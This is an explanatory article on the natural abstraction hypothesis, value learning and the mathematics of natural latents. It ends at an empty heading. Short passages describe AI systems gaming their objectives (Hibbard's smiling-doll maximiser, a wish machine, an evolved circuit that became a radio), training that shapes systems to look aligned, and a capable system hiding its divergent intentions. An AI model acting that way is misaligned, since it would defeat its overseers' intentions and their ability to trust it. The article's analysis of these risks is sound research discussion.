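# Natural abstractions and whether AI systems can learn human values as stable concepts

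## What an abstraction is and why value learning depends on it

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps the information relevant to some set of questions and drops the rest. Temperature, "tree" and "traffic jam" are all abstractions, and each stands in for a huge number of physical details that nobody tracks. Abstractions matter in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because people use them to express their intentions. Someone who asks an AI system to protect a forest is talking about trees, not molecules. If the system used very different abstractions, it might have no concept that corresponds to "tree".

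The natural abstraction hypothesis is roughly the claim that this mismatch will be rare, because many kinds of minds in the same environment end up with the same abstractions. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, developed the idea in posts on the forum LessWrong. His post "What is Abstraction?", which LessWrong's *Abstraction* index page dates to December 2019, opened the series *Abstraction 2020*. The series aimed at a theory of abstraction for agents that are part of the world they reason about.

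### Summaries and the questions they answer

A litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules. A complete description would need six numbers for each molecule, three for position and three for velocity, or roughly $10^{23}$ numbers in total. The ideal gas law, $P = NkT/V$, gives the pressure on the walls to a good approximation from just three numbers, the temperature $T$, the number of molecules $N$ and the volume $V$, where $k$ is a constant. Those three numbers don't help predict which molecule will strike the left wall next.

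A summary is good or bad only relative to a purpose. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) accordingly defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries that can answer a given set of queries about a system. Almost every abstraction "leaks", as programmers say, because some detail it drops makes the real system behave a little differently from what the summary predicts.

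If we can freely choose which questions an abstraction must answer, any summary counts as one, because we can pick the questions it happens to answer. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020), Wentworth fixed the questions by distance, proposing that abstraction in practice keeps the information relevant to things far away. For example, a driver planning a trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles can ignore the streets of the Bay Area when working out the route within Los Angeles, because only the choice of highway and the rough arrival time affect it.

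A tree is an everyday example of an abstraction. Wentworth (2020) notes in *Alignment By Default* that the word "tree" leaves out the positions of the cells and the pattern of the bark. These details make no difference to an observer across the field, because the random motion of the air in between wipes them out. The information that does reach the observer, such as the tree's height and location, is the sort of thing people use the word for. This summary works even though trees are messy products of evolution with no neat formula behind them, which is relevant to value learning because human values are messy products of evolution too.

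### World models, ontologies and latent variables

A world model is the part of a mind or AI system that predicts what it will observe. An ontology is the set of concepts the world model uses. Two systems can predict the same events equally well with different ontologies, which makes it harder to transfer a goal from one to the other.

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives a deliberately simple example. Programmers want a system to produce diamond. Its world model contains atoms, so they write a tool that finds the atoms in the model, and they train the system to rate outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system then learns more physics and adopts a more accurate model whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool searches this model for atoms and finds none. The system now counts zero diamond in every outcome it considers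 likely, so its choices depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. The goal was defined in terms of atoms, so it lost its connection to the model when the model improved.

The same difficulty applies to human goals. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth argues that what people care about cannot be a function of the physical world as such. The world consisted of quantum fields long before anyone had a concept of them. People's values apply to things in their own world models, like windows and trees, and those things may not correspond to anything in a different model, or even in the world.

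Most such things are latent variables, which are quantities in a model that are not observed directly but explain what is observed. For example, two thermometers at opposite ends of a room rise and fall together because both respond to the room's temperature, which nobody sees. "Tree" is a similar case. We see patches of green and brown, and supposing that a tree is there explains why the patches sway together in the wind and why they are still there in the morning.

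### Entropy and conditional entropy

Information theory supplies a way to measure how much a summary keeps. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty someone has about a quantity, in bits. A fair coin that has landed under a cup has an entropy of one bit, since one yes-or-no answer settles how it fell. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. For a quantity $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the formula is

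$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x).$$

Conditional entropy, written $H(X \mid Y)$, is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once someone knows $Y$. Suppose a friend peeks under the cup and calls "heads" or "tails". If she is always right, the conditional entropy of the coin given her call is zero. If she calls at random, the conditional entropy is still one bit. If she is wrong 11% of the time, whichever way the coin fell, it is about half a bit.

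How much a summary leaves out depends on the question it is used to answer. If someone tosses three fair coins and records only the number of heads, the record loses some information, because the full result has three bits of entropy and the count has about 1.8. A person who earns a dollar per head can still work out their earnings exactly from the count, so the conditional entropy of the earnings given the count is zero. For a person who bet on the first coin, the count only reduces the uncertainty about that coin from one bit to about 0.7.

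Millidge uses entropy to measure leaks. Given the summary, one assumes the most uncertain distribution over detailed states that is consistent with it. For a gas about which one knows only the average energy, this is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution. One then computes answers to the queries from that distribution and compares them with the correct answers for the real system. The leak is the gap between the two, and an abstraction that leaves no gap is perfect for those queries.

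### Why programmers cannot simply write human values down

Value learning means having an AI system learn its goal from evidence about what people want, instead of having programmers specify it. "Human values" here means whatever ranks things such as friends, health or forests as better or worse for people. Accounts differ on what that is. It might be what people choose, what they say when asked, or what they would endorse after long reflection, and these can conflict. Much of the technical literature does not address the question. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most of them do not define values and use "preferences" instead.

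The case against writing values down by hand is easiest to see in a proposal that Soares criticises. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple program to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building a powerful system that acts to bring about as much recognised happiness as possible. This goal depends only on how many human-shaped objects show signs of happiness, and not on how big those objects are or how much they matter morally. In all of human experience the three properties have gone together, because the human-shaped objects showing signs of happiness were nearly always people. But the largest count comes from very small mechanical dolls that take few resources to make, so a system pursuing the goal would try to make those. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

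More generally, when an objective depends on only some of the variables, the best solution often pushes the others to extreme values, and people may care about some of those variables. Patching the goal does not help much. If the dolls are forbidden, the system still tries to maximise the count, so it moves on to the nearest route that nobody has forbidden, such as direct stimulation of people's brains. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about an imaginary wish-granting machine, makes the same point. The machine has a regret button and steers away from any future in which its user presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him and the button stays unpressed, which satisfies the specification.

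Besides these thought experiments, Soares gives a real case. In 2002, Bird and Layzell reported on an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to produce an oscillating circuit. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The designers had not considered radio as a variable. This supports the claim that a search will find dimensions its designers left out, but it does not show that human values have so many essential dimensions that losing one would be a disaster. Soares assumes that thesis, known as the fragility of value, without arguing for it. If it is false, a short written goal might be imperfect without being disastrous.

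His alternative starts from an analogy with vision. Programmers can train a system to recognise cats in videos, even though nobody can write a formal test for whether a video contains one. Perhaps a system could learn what to value in the same indirect way.

### What a learner needs before the first example

Learning from examples is also difficult because people care about far more than their actions can ever demonstrate. An AI system has to predict the rest from a small sample, which De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*.

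Whether an AI system can learn human values depends on which concepts it considers plausible to begin with. Wentworth illustrates this in the AXRP interview with a baby learning the word "apple". If each picture consists of a million bits, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible pictures, and so $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort them into apples and everything else. A learner that treated all of these ways as equally likely would need about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ labelled pictures to find the right one. Babies need only one or two, so they must start out with strong expectations about which groupings of things are likely to have a word.

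If the things people value are abstractions, and an AI system's world model already contains roughly the same ones, then the system only has to learn how people rank a fairly short list of things, rather than search through every conceivable ranking of arrangements of quantum fields. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, goes further and claims that if human values were themselves a natural abstraction, a training process could teach them with little data, even to a system that did not yet represent them. The example of the baby does not establish any of this for AI systems, because human babies share a brain design with the adults who coined the words. An AI system will also start with strong expectations, but whether they resemble human ones is an open empirical question.

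### Three questions that people run together

"Can an AI system learn human values?" can mean at least three things:

1. Does the system have the concept?
2. Is it the right concept in unfamiliar cases?
3. Does the system act on it?

To use an AI system's concept of human values, an engineer needs to find a part of the system that corresponds to it. Wentworth imagines a perfect simulation of some people, molecule by molecule. It can predict everything they will ever do, so in one sense it contains their values, just as the people do, but nobody could point to where. For trees, some neural networks do have a part that corresponds to the concept, either a single artificial neuron or a simple combination of a few, which responds when a tree is in the picture.

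A system can learn a concept that fits all its examples and is still the wrong one. Soares retells an old machine learning parable in which a program learns to tell photographs of woods with a hidden tank from photographs of empty woods. It does very well even on pictures held back from training, but then fails on new ones. The tank pictures all came from a cloudy day and the others from a sunny day, and the program had learned to detect brightness. A value learner could go wrong the same way. If its good examples are happy people and its bad examples are suffering people, the concept "things that look and sound like happy people" fits the data perfectly. Few trainers would think to rule that concept out by including a smiling doll with a low rating.

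Learning the right concept of human values does not guarantee that a system will act on it. People understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, yet they use contraceptives without regret. Soares argues that a system may likewise understand exactly what its makers intended but have no motive to do it, unless they built it to have that motive.

Confusion between understanding human values and acting on them has made at least one dispute harder to follow. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, follows instructions and keeps within moral limits fairly well. People have argued over whether this should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Soares, think alignment is easier than they had supposed. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, an essay in that dispute, opens by urging readers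 not to take it as claiming that those researchers expected AI systems to fail to understand human values.

A system could learn human values without being aligned with them, so the two outcomes need separate odds. In 2020 Wentworth estimated a roughly 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple, findable representation of human values. If they did, he gave only a 10–20% chance that further training on human data or feedback would produce a system aligned with those values. These are one researcher's guesses, and he said he was not very confident in the first. He thought the second step would most likely fail because training would shape the system to look as though it was doing what people wanted.

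## The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is partly a claim about the world and partly a claim about the minds in it. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, split it into three:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
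3. Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

An engineer who hopes to find the concept "tree" inside an AI system needs all three claims to be true. If only the second were false, AI systems would agree with one another on concepts that no person had. If only the third were false, people's concepts would summarize the world well, but an AI system might still use different ones.

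### How each claim could fail

A gear illustrates abstractability in its simplest form. It contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but someone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs to know only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth's broader evidence is the success of science. Billions of things, including the phase of the moon, might conceivably affect how fast a sled slides down a hill, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets a consistent speed. In a set of slides, Wentworth argues that something like this must be true fairly often, or science would not work the way it does.

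Chaos is one reason to expect the natural abstraction hypothesis to hold. When billiard balls bounce around a box without losing energy, a tiny error in the measured angle of one ball grows with every collision, and soon nobody can predict where the balls are. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so those three facts remain useful for prediction after the other initial measurements have become useless.

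Abstractability would be false if detailed simulations of ordinary systems showed that predicting distant events usually takes nearly as many numbers as describing the whole system. Wentworth ran a first small test on a randomly connected network in which each variable is a noisy weighted sum of some others. According to a summary in the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, he took two distant regions of 110 variables each and found that the information they shared had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. This is encouraging, but a random linear network is very different from an ordinary system such as a forest.

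It is also unclear how small a summary has to be. One commenter pointed out that someone who knows the quantities in the ideal gas law can still predict a little better by checking for air currents in the box. There may be no sharp point at which a summary is complete, with each added detail improving predictions less than the last. The same commenter thought the social sciences were an exception to the pattern of the sled. That would be bad for value learning, because human values are closer to the subject matter of the social sciences than to mechanics.

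The random network can't test human-compatibility, since people have no words for its parts. For that, Wentworth suggested simulating some realistic objects as a large number of small pieces. Write $x_0$ for the starting positions and velocities of all the pieces, and $x_T$ for the final ones. A small change $\delta x_0$ at the start then changes the end by about

$$\delta x_T \approx J\,\delta x_0, \qquad J = \frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x_0}.$$

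If abstractability holds, most small changes to a system's initial state barely affect its final state, and only a few directions of change matter. Singular value decomposition of $J$, the matrix relating small initial changes to final ones, finds those directions. Human-compatibility predicts that each direction should involve the parts of one object that a person would recognise, such as a single wheel. That claim would be in doubt if methods like this repeatedly produced summaries that predicted well but matched nothing people talk about. A reader tried a small version with simulated particles, but the test was inconclusive because the entries of $J$ grew extremely large even when the arrangement looked stable.

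Convergence concerns what goes on inside a system, and Wentworth confirmed in the comments that agreement in behaviour alone would not be enough. To refute the claim, a researcher would have to look inside capable systems that had learned from the same environment and find that they summarise it differently. Researchers have since made such comparisons between many trained networks, and between networks and human brains. Wentworth never meant convergence to cover every possible mind. In 2021 he wasn't sure which minds it covered, but he thought the answer involved limited computing power and a process of selection such as evolution or the training of a neural network.

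### One correct set of concepts or a limited menu

A commenter on the 2021 post distinguished two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, each environment has one natural set of concepts, and capable minds end up with it. In the weak version, there is a limited range of useful concepts, and different minds choose different ones.

The reader thought the strong version was pretty much false. Humans all have nearly the same kind of brain, yet languages, cultures and academic fields divide up the world in different ways, and rival scientific schools describe the same phenomenon with different theories. Another commenter gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigation. A navigator sailing between two islands imagines a third island off to the side and tracks its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, even though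 it is sometimes purely imaginary. The navigators, in turn, had great difficulty with the bird's-eye maps that modern sailors use. This counts against a single correct set of concepts for navigation, but it's compatible with a menu, especially since outsiders did eventually work out what the third island was for.

For alignment, the two versions differ mostly in how much work the engineer has to do. If the strong version were true, an engineer could assume that an AI system's concept of a tree was the human one. Under the weak version, the human concept is probably among the system's many concepts, and the engineer needs a reliable way to recognise it. The reader was still optimistic, provided there were few enough concepts to search. However, the system may also use good concepts that people haven't discovered. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and people today may lack something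 equally basic.

### Why the menu might be discrete

Wentworth claims that the set of natural abstractions is roughly discrete, meaning that no natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to another. On this view, a mind may use the concept "tree" or do without it, but there is no continuous range of slightly different tree-like concepts that it could gradually move through.

Experience and interests still affect which concepts a mind picks. Prehistoric people on an island near the equator would never have needed a concept of snow. An alien that watched the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of trees. On Wentworth's view, though, interests don't affect which concepts are available. If he is right, engineers could specify a human concept precisely without a detailed model of human values. They would only need to indicate it roughly, because no other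 natural concept would be close enough to confuse with it.

His main evidence is again that people need only a few examples to learn a word, as with the baby learning "apple". The argument allows some people to divide up the world more finely than others. A language can have seventeen words for kinds of snow, as long as each is unambiguous. But this evidence comes only from humans, and the claim has to cover machines too.

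One commenter doubted that concepts are discrete, using the example of a picture of a dog that has to be sent with only 100 colours. The best palette depends on how one measures error, and would presumably shift a little if the dog were slightly different. The commenter asked why concepts shouldn't shift in the same continuous way when a mind's goals, senses or training change. Wentworth answered with a scatter of points that form six clumps. Different clustering programs will draw the edges of each clump slightly differently, but they will find six groups, or perhaps two or three if they ignore one dimension, with no smooth range of answers in between. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that concepts are "roughly" discrete. It still leaves room for two minds to have slightly different versions of the same concept, and slight differences could matter a great deal once a powerful system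 starts optimising for one of them.

A harder problem arises when even the best summary is too big for a mind to hold. The mind then has to drop some of the relevant information, and its goals will influence which parts go. Similarly, lossless compression can ignore what a file is for, but lossy compression has to take into account what the user can do without. Wentworth responded that people can use a concept without holding the full summary. For example, they can talk about the DNA that trees of one kind share, and reason about how to estimate it, although nobody memorizes a genome. When people first saw under a microscope that wood consists of cells, they learned something new about trees and didn't conclude that the things in the forest had never been trees. Wentworth's response explains well how two people can mean the same thing by "tree" while knowing different facts about trees, but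 it does less to show that minds with limited room will settle on the same things to talk about.

### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post written during a fellowship on the theory of agents, rejects convergence altogether. According to the post, minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds are similar, and the structure of the world plays little part. The argument covers four ways two minds can differ.

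Two of them are simple. A system with a colour camera will form the concept "blue", but an otherwise identical system that sees in black and white will not. A person who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one. To isolate the other two, limits on computation and goals, the post describes a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. The player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square it is on. At the end, it gets a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for each of the 36 squares, so it never needs the concept "top half". A program that has to be short will group the squares into two halves. A second short program that gets points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle will probably form the concepts "rim" and "middle" rather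 than halves, even though it has the same world, senses and memory as the first short program.

Nobody trained the programs in this thought experiment, but the predicted results are hard to dispute. A defender of the hypothesis could restrict it to minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, but that comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

The first reply in the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural* rejected most of those restrictions. It accepted that the systems must share an environment. Different senses are less of an obstacle, because capable minds can form concepts of things they can't sense, as people have with infrared light and radio waves. The reply agreed that if systems with different limits and goals failed to converge, this would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis, provided the systems had become capable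 at a wide range of tasks. The players of the grid game are extremely narrow systems, and a narrow or weak system may use only a few of the available abstractions.

The reply argued that a system must use natural abstractions to reason both correctly and efficiently, which is a reason to expect capable systems to converge on them. Simulating every particle would give the right answer but take an absurd amount of computing power, while poor abstractions take little computing power but give wrong answers. A system with varied goals has a further reason to learn natural abstractions. Similarly, someone playing a game whose winning condition is revealed only near the end does well to keep track of whatever would help with many possible conditions.

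Another commenter modified the game so that both players share a board. Each now has to predict what the other will do, so each needs the other's concepts as well as its own. Wentworth had accepted a general form of this point in 2021, when he agreed that a concept can become natural because influential agents use it. This matters for AI systems on Earth because people are a large part of their environment. A system might need a human concept to predict what people will do, even if it has no other reason to form that concept. But it could use the concept to predict people without using it to describe the world or choose goals.

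With these replies, the hypothesis is narrower than its slogan suggests. It covers capable, general-purpose minds, and predicts only that weaker ones will draw their concepts from the same set. The grid game doesn't refute this narrower hypothesis, but it does mean that a fair test requires systems that are highly capable and very different in their goals and construction.

### The gas in a box

In 2026 the objection about observers was extended to the gas in a box, the example that had seemed safest. Physicists who derive thermodynamics from the mechanics of molecules have to make choices that mechanics doesn't settle, so another capable observer might not arrive at the same concepts of temperature, pressure and entropy.

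In thermodynamics, for example, Boltzmann's entropy depends on the number of molecular arrangements compatible with what an observer sees on the large scale. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements. To get a finite number, a physicist divides the possibilities into cells and counts the cells, but nothing in the mechanics of the gas determines how to draw them. An exact calculation without cells gives an entropy that never changes, and the familiar increase appears only after someone chooses a coarser description.

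The laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse, so explaining why entropy increases towards the future requires another assumption, usually that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Temperature also does not correspond to a single property of particles. In an ideal gas it depends on the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but a gas of photons also has a temperature, even though it contains no molecules.

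These points about physics are correct, but they count against entropy more than against the variables in Wentworth's example. When a physicist uses equal cells and changes their size, the entropy of every state shifts by the same constant, so the differences between states stay the same. The total energy, the number of molecules and the volume don't depend on the cells. A summary can also be useful to every observer even if what it describes microscopically varies between materials.

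Unusual goals also change the summary less than one might expect. Suppose an observer cares only about where one particular molecule of a gas will be in a minute. Her measurements have limited precision, and chaos magnifies the errors so fast that she can't predict the molecule's position any better than the ordinary variables allow. An observer with extraordinarily precise instruments could do better for a while. So the natural summary of a gas depends on the observer, but a huge range of observers will share it. It is much less clear whether as wide a range would share concepts like "friend" or "fair", since no conserved quantity fixes them.

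### Whether anyone can test it

One complaint in the exchange under *Abstractions are not Natural* was that whenever somebody points out that many systems don't share abstractions, defenders of the hypothesis agree, but turn to another part of it and don't treat the point as evidence against it. The post's author suggested dropping the name for a while and discussing plain statements about the world. The replies somewhat supported the complaint, as one commenter took the hypothesis to be mainly about the kinds of environment that exist, and another took it to be about how much of people's shared understanding comes from their shared surroundings.

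The complaint applies more to the slogan than to the three claims, since each claim has a result that would count against it. But "most", "wide variety" and "approximately" all need numbers, and without them a defender can explain away a lot of contrary evidence. American law, for instance, used to give landowners control of everything above their land to an indefinite height, and dropped this when aeroplanes arrived. One commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* thought this showed a concept changing to suit what people wanted, while Wentworth thought people had corrected a bad definition of a concept that had stayed the same. He may be right about land, but if every change of meaning can count as a better definition, changes of meaning can't be used to test the hypothesis.

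*Abstractions are not Natural* suggests some ways to make the hypothesis precise. One is to measure how much two goals must differ to produce very different concepts. The hypothesis could then be that only extreme differences in goals do this. Another is to prove that an agent can't pursue its goals any better than chance unless it uses the natural abstractions. The post's author had not come across any work of either kind.

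Wentworth's preferred test uses what he calls an abstraction thermometer, an algorithm that takes in an environment and returns its abstractions in a standard form. Researchers would run it on the real world and check whether it returned things that people recognise. In 2021 he wrote that even the tools for such a test did not exist, and he set out to build them. *Natural Abstractions*, a review by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, later broke his programme into separate claims, formally proved several results and criticised the programme's progress and methods. By then, almost two years after his announcement, there had been no major experiment. Wentworth defended this by saying that he was still working out the details he needed to judge whether an experiment measured the right thing. Working in that order is sensible, but it left the hypothesis with much more theory than evidence.

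### If the hypothesis fails

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far more pessimistic about alignment than Wentworth. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) gave his best guess that most of the gap came from a single disagreement over Yudkowsky's expectation that advanced AI systems will have concepts utterly unlike human ones, at least where it matters. Wentworth also worked out what he would expect if he were wrong.

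Wentworth considers an extreme failure of the hypothesis, in which nobody can translate human concepts faithfully into the AI system's ontology, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. Full value alignment would then be impossible, because nothing in the system would correspond to what people value. Reliable instruction following would also be impossible, because the system couldn't represent what the instructions mean. Corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown, would be impossible too, unless it is a concept so natural that even a very alien mind would have it.

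A system with the goal of keeping humans around would act on its own concept of "humans". It would replace people with anything that fitted the concept and took fewer resources, much as a system pursuing Hibbard's goal would make tiny smiling dolls. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside AI systems, would find at best rough correlations that break down in new situations. Wentworth expects all of these problems to get worse as systems become more powerful. A capable system would also have a reason to hide its intentions, because it would understand that its goals were bound to diverge from human ones.

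In that world, Wentworth writes, a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable. He gave about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky was basically right about the disagreement. Yudkowsky replied that he did expect some overlap on things like electrons, but much less on concepts that depend on a mind's own workings. The extreme failure is a simplification, and in Wentworth's more realistic version, a translation exists but is so long that engineers would need great precision to get it into the system.

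If the hypothesis holds, the ordinary technical approaches to alignment become possible again. Somebody still has to make one of them work.

One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* objected that a system that couldn't represent human concepts couldn't read human science either. It would have to rediscover physics through its own experiments, which takes time and equipment, and it would be bad at manipulating people it didn't understand. This makes a total failure of translation look less dangerous than it does in Wentworth's story. The objection applies much less to a partial failure, in which a system shares the concepts in a physics textbook but lacks the ones people use to say what they want.

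## Natural latents: a mathematical test for shared concepts

If some human concepts translate into an AI system's ontology and others don't, it would help to know in advance which ones do. An engineer can examine a human concept directly but may know very little about how a future system will model the world. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) looked for a condition that someone can check on their own concept and that guarantees it translates into the concepts of any other mind that makes the same predictions. A latent variable that satisfies both parts of this condition, mediation and redundancy, is called a natural latent.

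### Two agents who make the same predictions

Suppose Alice and Bob both watch two thermometers at opposite ends of a room. Call the readings $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each of them has a model, $M^A$ or $M^B$, that explains the readings with a latent variable, $\Lambda^A$ or $\Lambda^B$. Alice's latent variable might be the temperature in degrees Celsius, and Bob's might be the average kinetic energy of the air molecules. They give the same probability to every pair of readings:

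$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^A] = P[X_1, X_2 \mid M^B].$$

This agreement doesn't force the latent variables to match, an instance of a general problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In the thermometer example, Alice can calculate her latent variable (temperature) from Bob's (energy). It is harder for her to be sure that she could do this with any latent variable Bob might have that explained why the two readings are correlated.

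Mathematically, Alice wants $\Lambda^A$ to be a function of $\Lambda^B$, so that the value of Bob's variable determines the value of hers. If Alice is a human and Bob is an AI system, such a function means that the system's concepts contain the information in the human's concept. Alice may still not understand everything else the system's concepts contain.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable $\Lambda$ mediates between two observations if they are independent of each other once someone knows $\Lambda$:

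$$P[X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda] = P[X_1 \mid \Lambda]\,P[X_2 \mid \Lambda].$$

For example, past rolls of a loaded die can help a gambler predict future rolls only if the gambler doesn't already know the die's exact bias. The bias therefore mediates between the rolls. Wentworth and Lorell assume mediation for both agents because a latent variable is supposed to explain all of the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

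Redundancy is the condition that each observation alone is enough to determine the latent variable. There must be functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant in this sense, because any small patch of the frame reveals it.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. The first observation, $X_1$, always mediates, because once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds no information about it. A constant is always redundant, because its value is known without looking at either observation. Satisfying both conditions is much harder, since the variable must account for everything the two observations have in common and also be fully determined by each observation alone.

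The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. If two chunks of gas at equilibrium are some distance apart and each has a huge number of molecules, measuring either chunk gives almost exactly the same temperature. Someone who knows that temperature can learn almost nothing more about the motion in one chunk from the detailed motion in the other. Conserved quantities in general behave like this, including the total energy of the billiard balls in a box.

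Real cases are approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits how badly a variable fails each condition. For two observations, the mediation error is the amount that $X_2$ still reveals about $X_1$ to someone who knows $\Lambda$:

$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} = H(X_1 \mid \Lambda) - H(X_1 \mid X_2, \Lambda).$$

The redundancy error is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing only one observation, whichever of the two is less informative:

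$$\epsilon_{\text{red}} = \max\{H(\Lambda \mid X_1),\; H(\Lambda \mid X_2)\}.$$

An exact natural latent has zero for both.

### Why a mediator determines any redundant variable

The central theorem is that if $\Lambda$ is a mediator and $\Lambda'$ is redundant over the same observations, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$. This is because each of the two observations reveals $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ is part of what they have in common, and a mediator has to account for everything they share.

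The approximate version follows from the same reasoning. Suppose Bob knows $\Lambda$ but is still unsure about $\Lambda'$. Divide his uncertainty into the part that seeing $X_1$ would remove and the part that it wouldn't. The part it wouldn't remove is at most $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$. The part it would remove is information that $X_1$ carries beyond what is in $\Lambda$. Since $X_2$ also reveals $\Lambda'$, except for at most $H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$ bits, the two observations must share the rest of that information. But the mediation error limits how much they can share beyond $\Lambda$. Adding up the pieces gives

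$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{med}} + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

If all three terms on the right are zero, the left side is also zero, and $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. If they are small, Bob is nearly certain of $\Lambda'$.

Suppose Alice's latent variable is natural, so it is both a mediator and redundant. Every mediator determines it because it is redundant, and it determines every redundant variable because it is a mediator. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. If Bob's latent variable is also natural, each determines the other, so the two carry the same information under different labels, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

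Bob's latent variable mediates by assumption, so it determines Alice's, which gives her the guarantee. Conversely, only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the complete first observation, $X_1$, as his latent variable, since it always mediates, so the guarantee requires $X_1$ to determine Alice's variable. He could equally use $X_2$, so $X_2$ must determine it too, and these two requirements together are exactly the redundancy condition.

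The second direction depends on letting Bob use such unhelpful latent variables. A capable system probably wouldn't explain the readings on two thermometers by treating one reading as the cause of both. If Alice knew enough about Bob to rule that out, some concepts that fail redundancy might still translate. So if a concept isn't a natural latent, that only means its translation isn't guaranteed.

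### An example with one shared bit

Suppose Alice and Bob both see the result of the same fair coin toss, $B$, and each also sees the result of a private toss. Alice observes $X_1 = (B, N_1)$ and Bob observes $X_2 = (B, N_2)$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the private tosses and all three tosses are independent. The shared bit $B$ is an exact natural latent because either observation reveals it and the two observations are independent given $B$. Any latent variable that explains the connection between $X_1$ and $X_2$ must include $B$.

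Now suppose the second observation misreports the shared bit 10% of the time. Call the reported bit $B'$. The original bit $B$ still mediates exactly, because the misreports are random and have nothing to do with $X_1$. But someone who sees only $X_2$ can no longer be sure of $B$, and the remaining uncertainty is

$$H(B \mid X_2) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

That is almost half of the one bit there was to know. Even a 1% error rate leaves about 0.08 bits.

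The loss has real consequences for translation. Alice could believe that the first observation has the true bit and the second sometimes misreports it, while Bob believes the reverse. Their predictions are identical, because a 10% chance that the bits differ looks the same either way. But Alice's latent variable is $B$ and Bob's is $B'$, so their concepts disagree one time in ten, and nothing in either observation can settle who is right. Nor does any other choice of variable help much:

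| Latent variable | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The bit in the first observation, $B$ | 0 | 0.47 |
| The bit in the second observation, $B'$ | 0 | 0.47 |
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 |

Repeated reports reduce the uncertainty quickly. If the second observation contains three independent reports of $B$, each wrong 10% of the time, the uncertainty falls to about 0.14 bits. With five reports, it falls to about 0.04 bits. Temperature does so well because each chunk of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, and each molecule provides a little evidence about the temperature.

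For the same reason, it matters how someone groups the data. A single roll of a loaded die gives very little information about the bias, so the bias is far from redundant over single rolls. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two observations of 500 each. Either half then gives a good estimate of the bias, and the halves are independent given the bias. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) uses the same example with two sets of 1,000 rolls, and adds that the rolls determine the bias only to reasonable precision.

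In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches will have the same median unless the coin is close to fair. The uncertainty about the first median, given the second batch, is 0.058 bits by computer calculation.

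We can check that number roughly. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is quite uncertain only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. Carol gives that range a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty within it is at most one bit, so the average uncertainty should be around 0.06 bits. The general theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within $0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate halves this bound, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

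### Many observations have no natural latent

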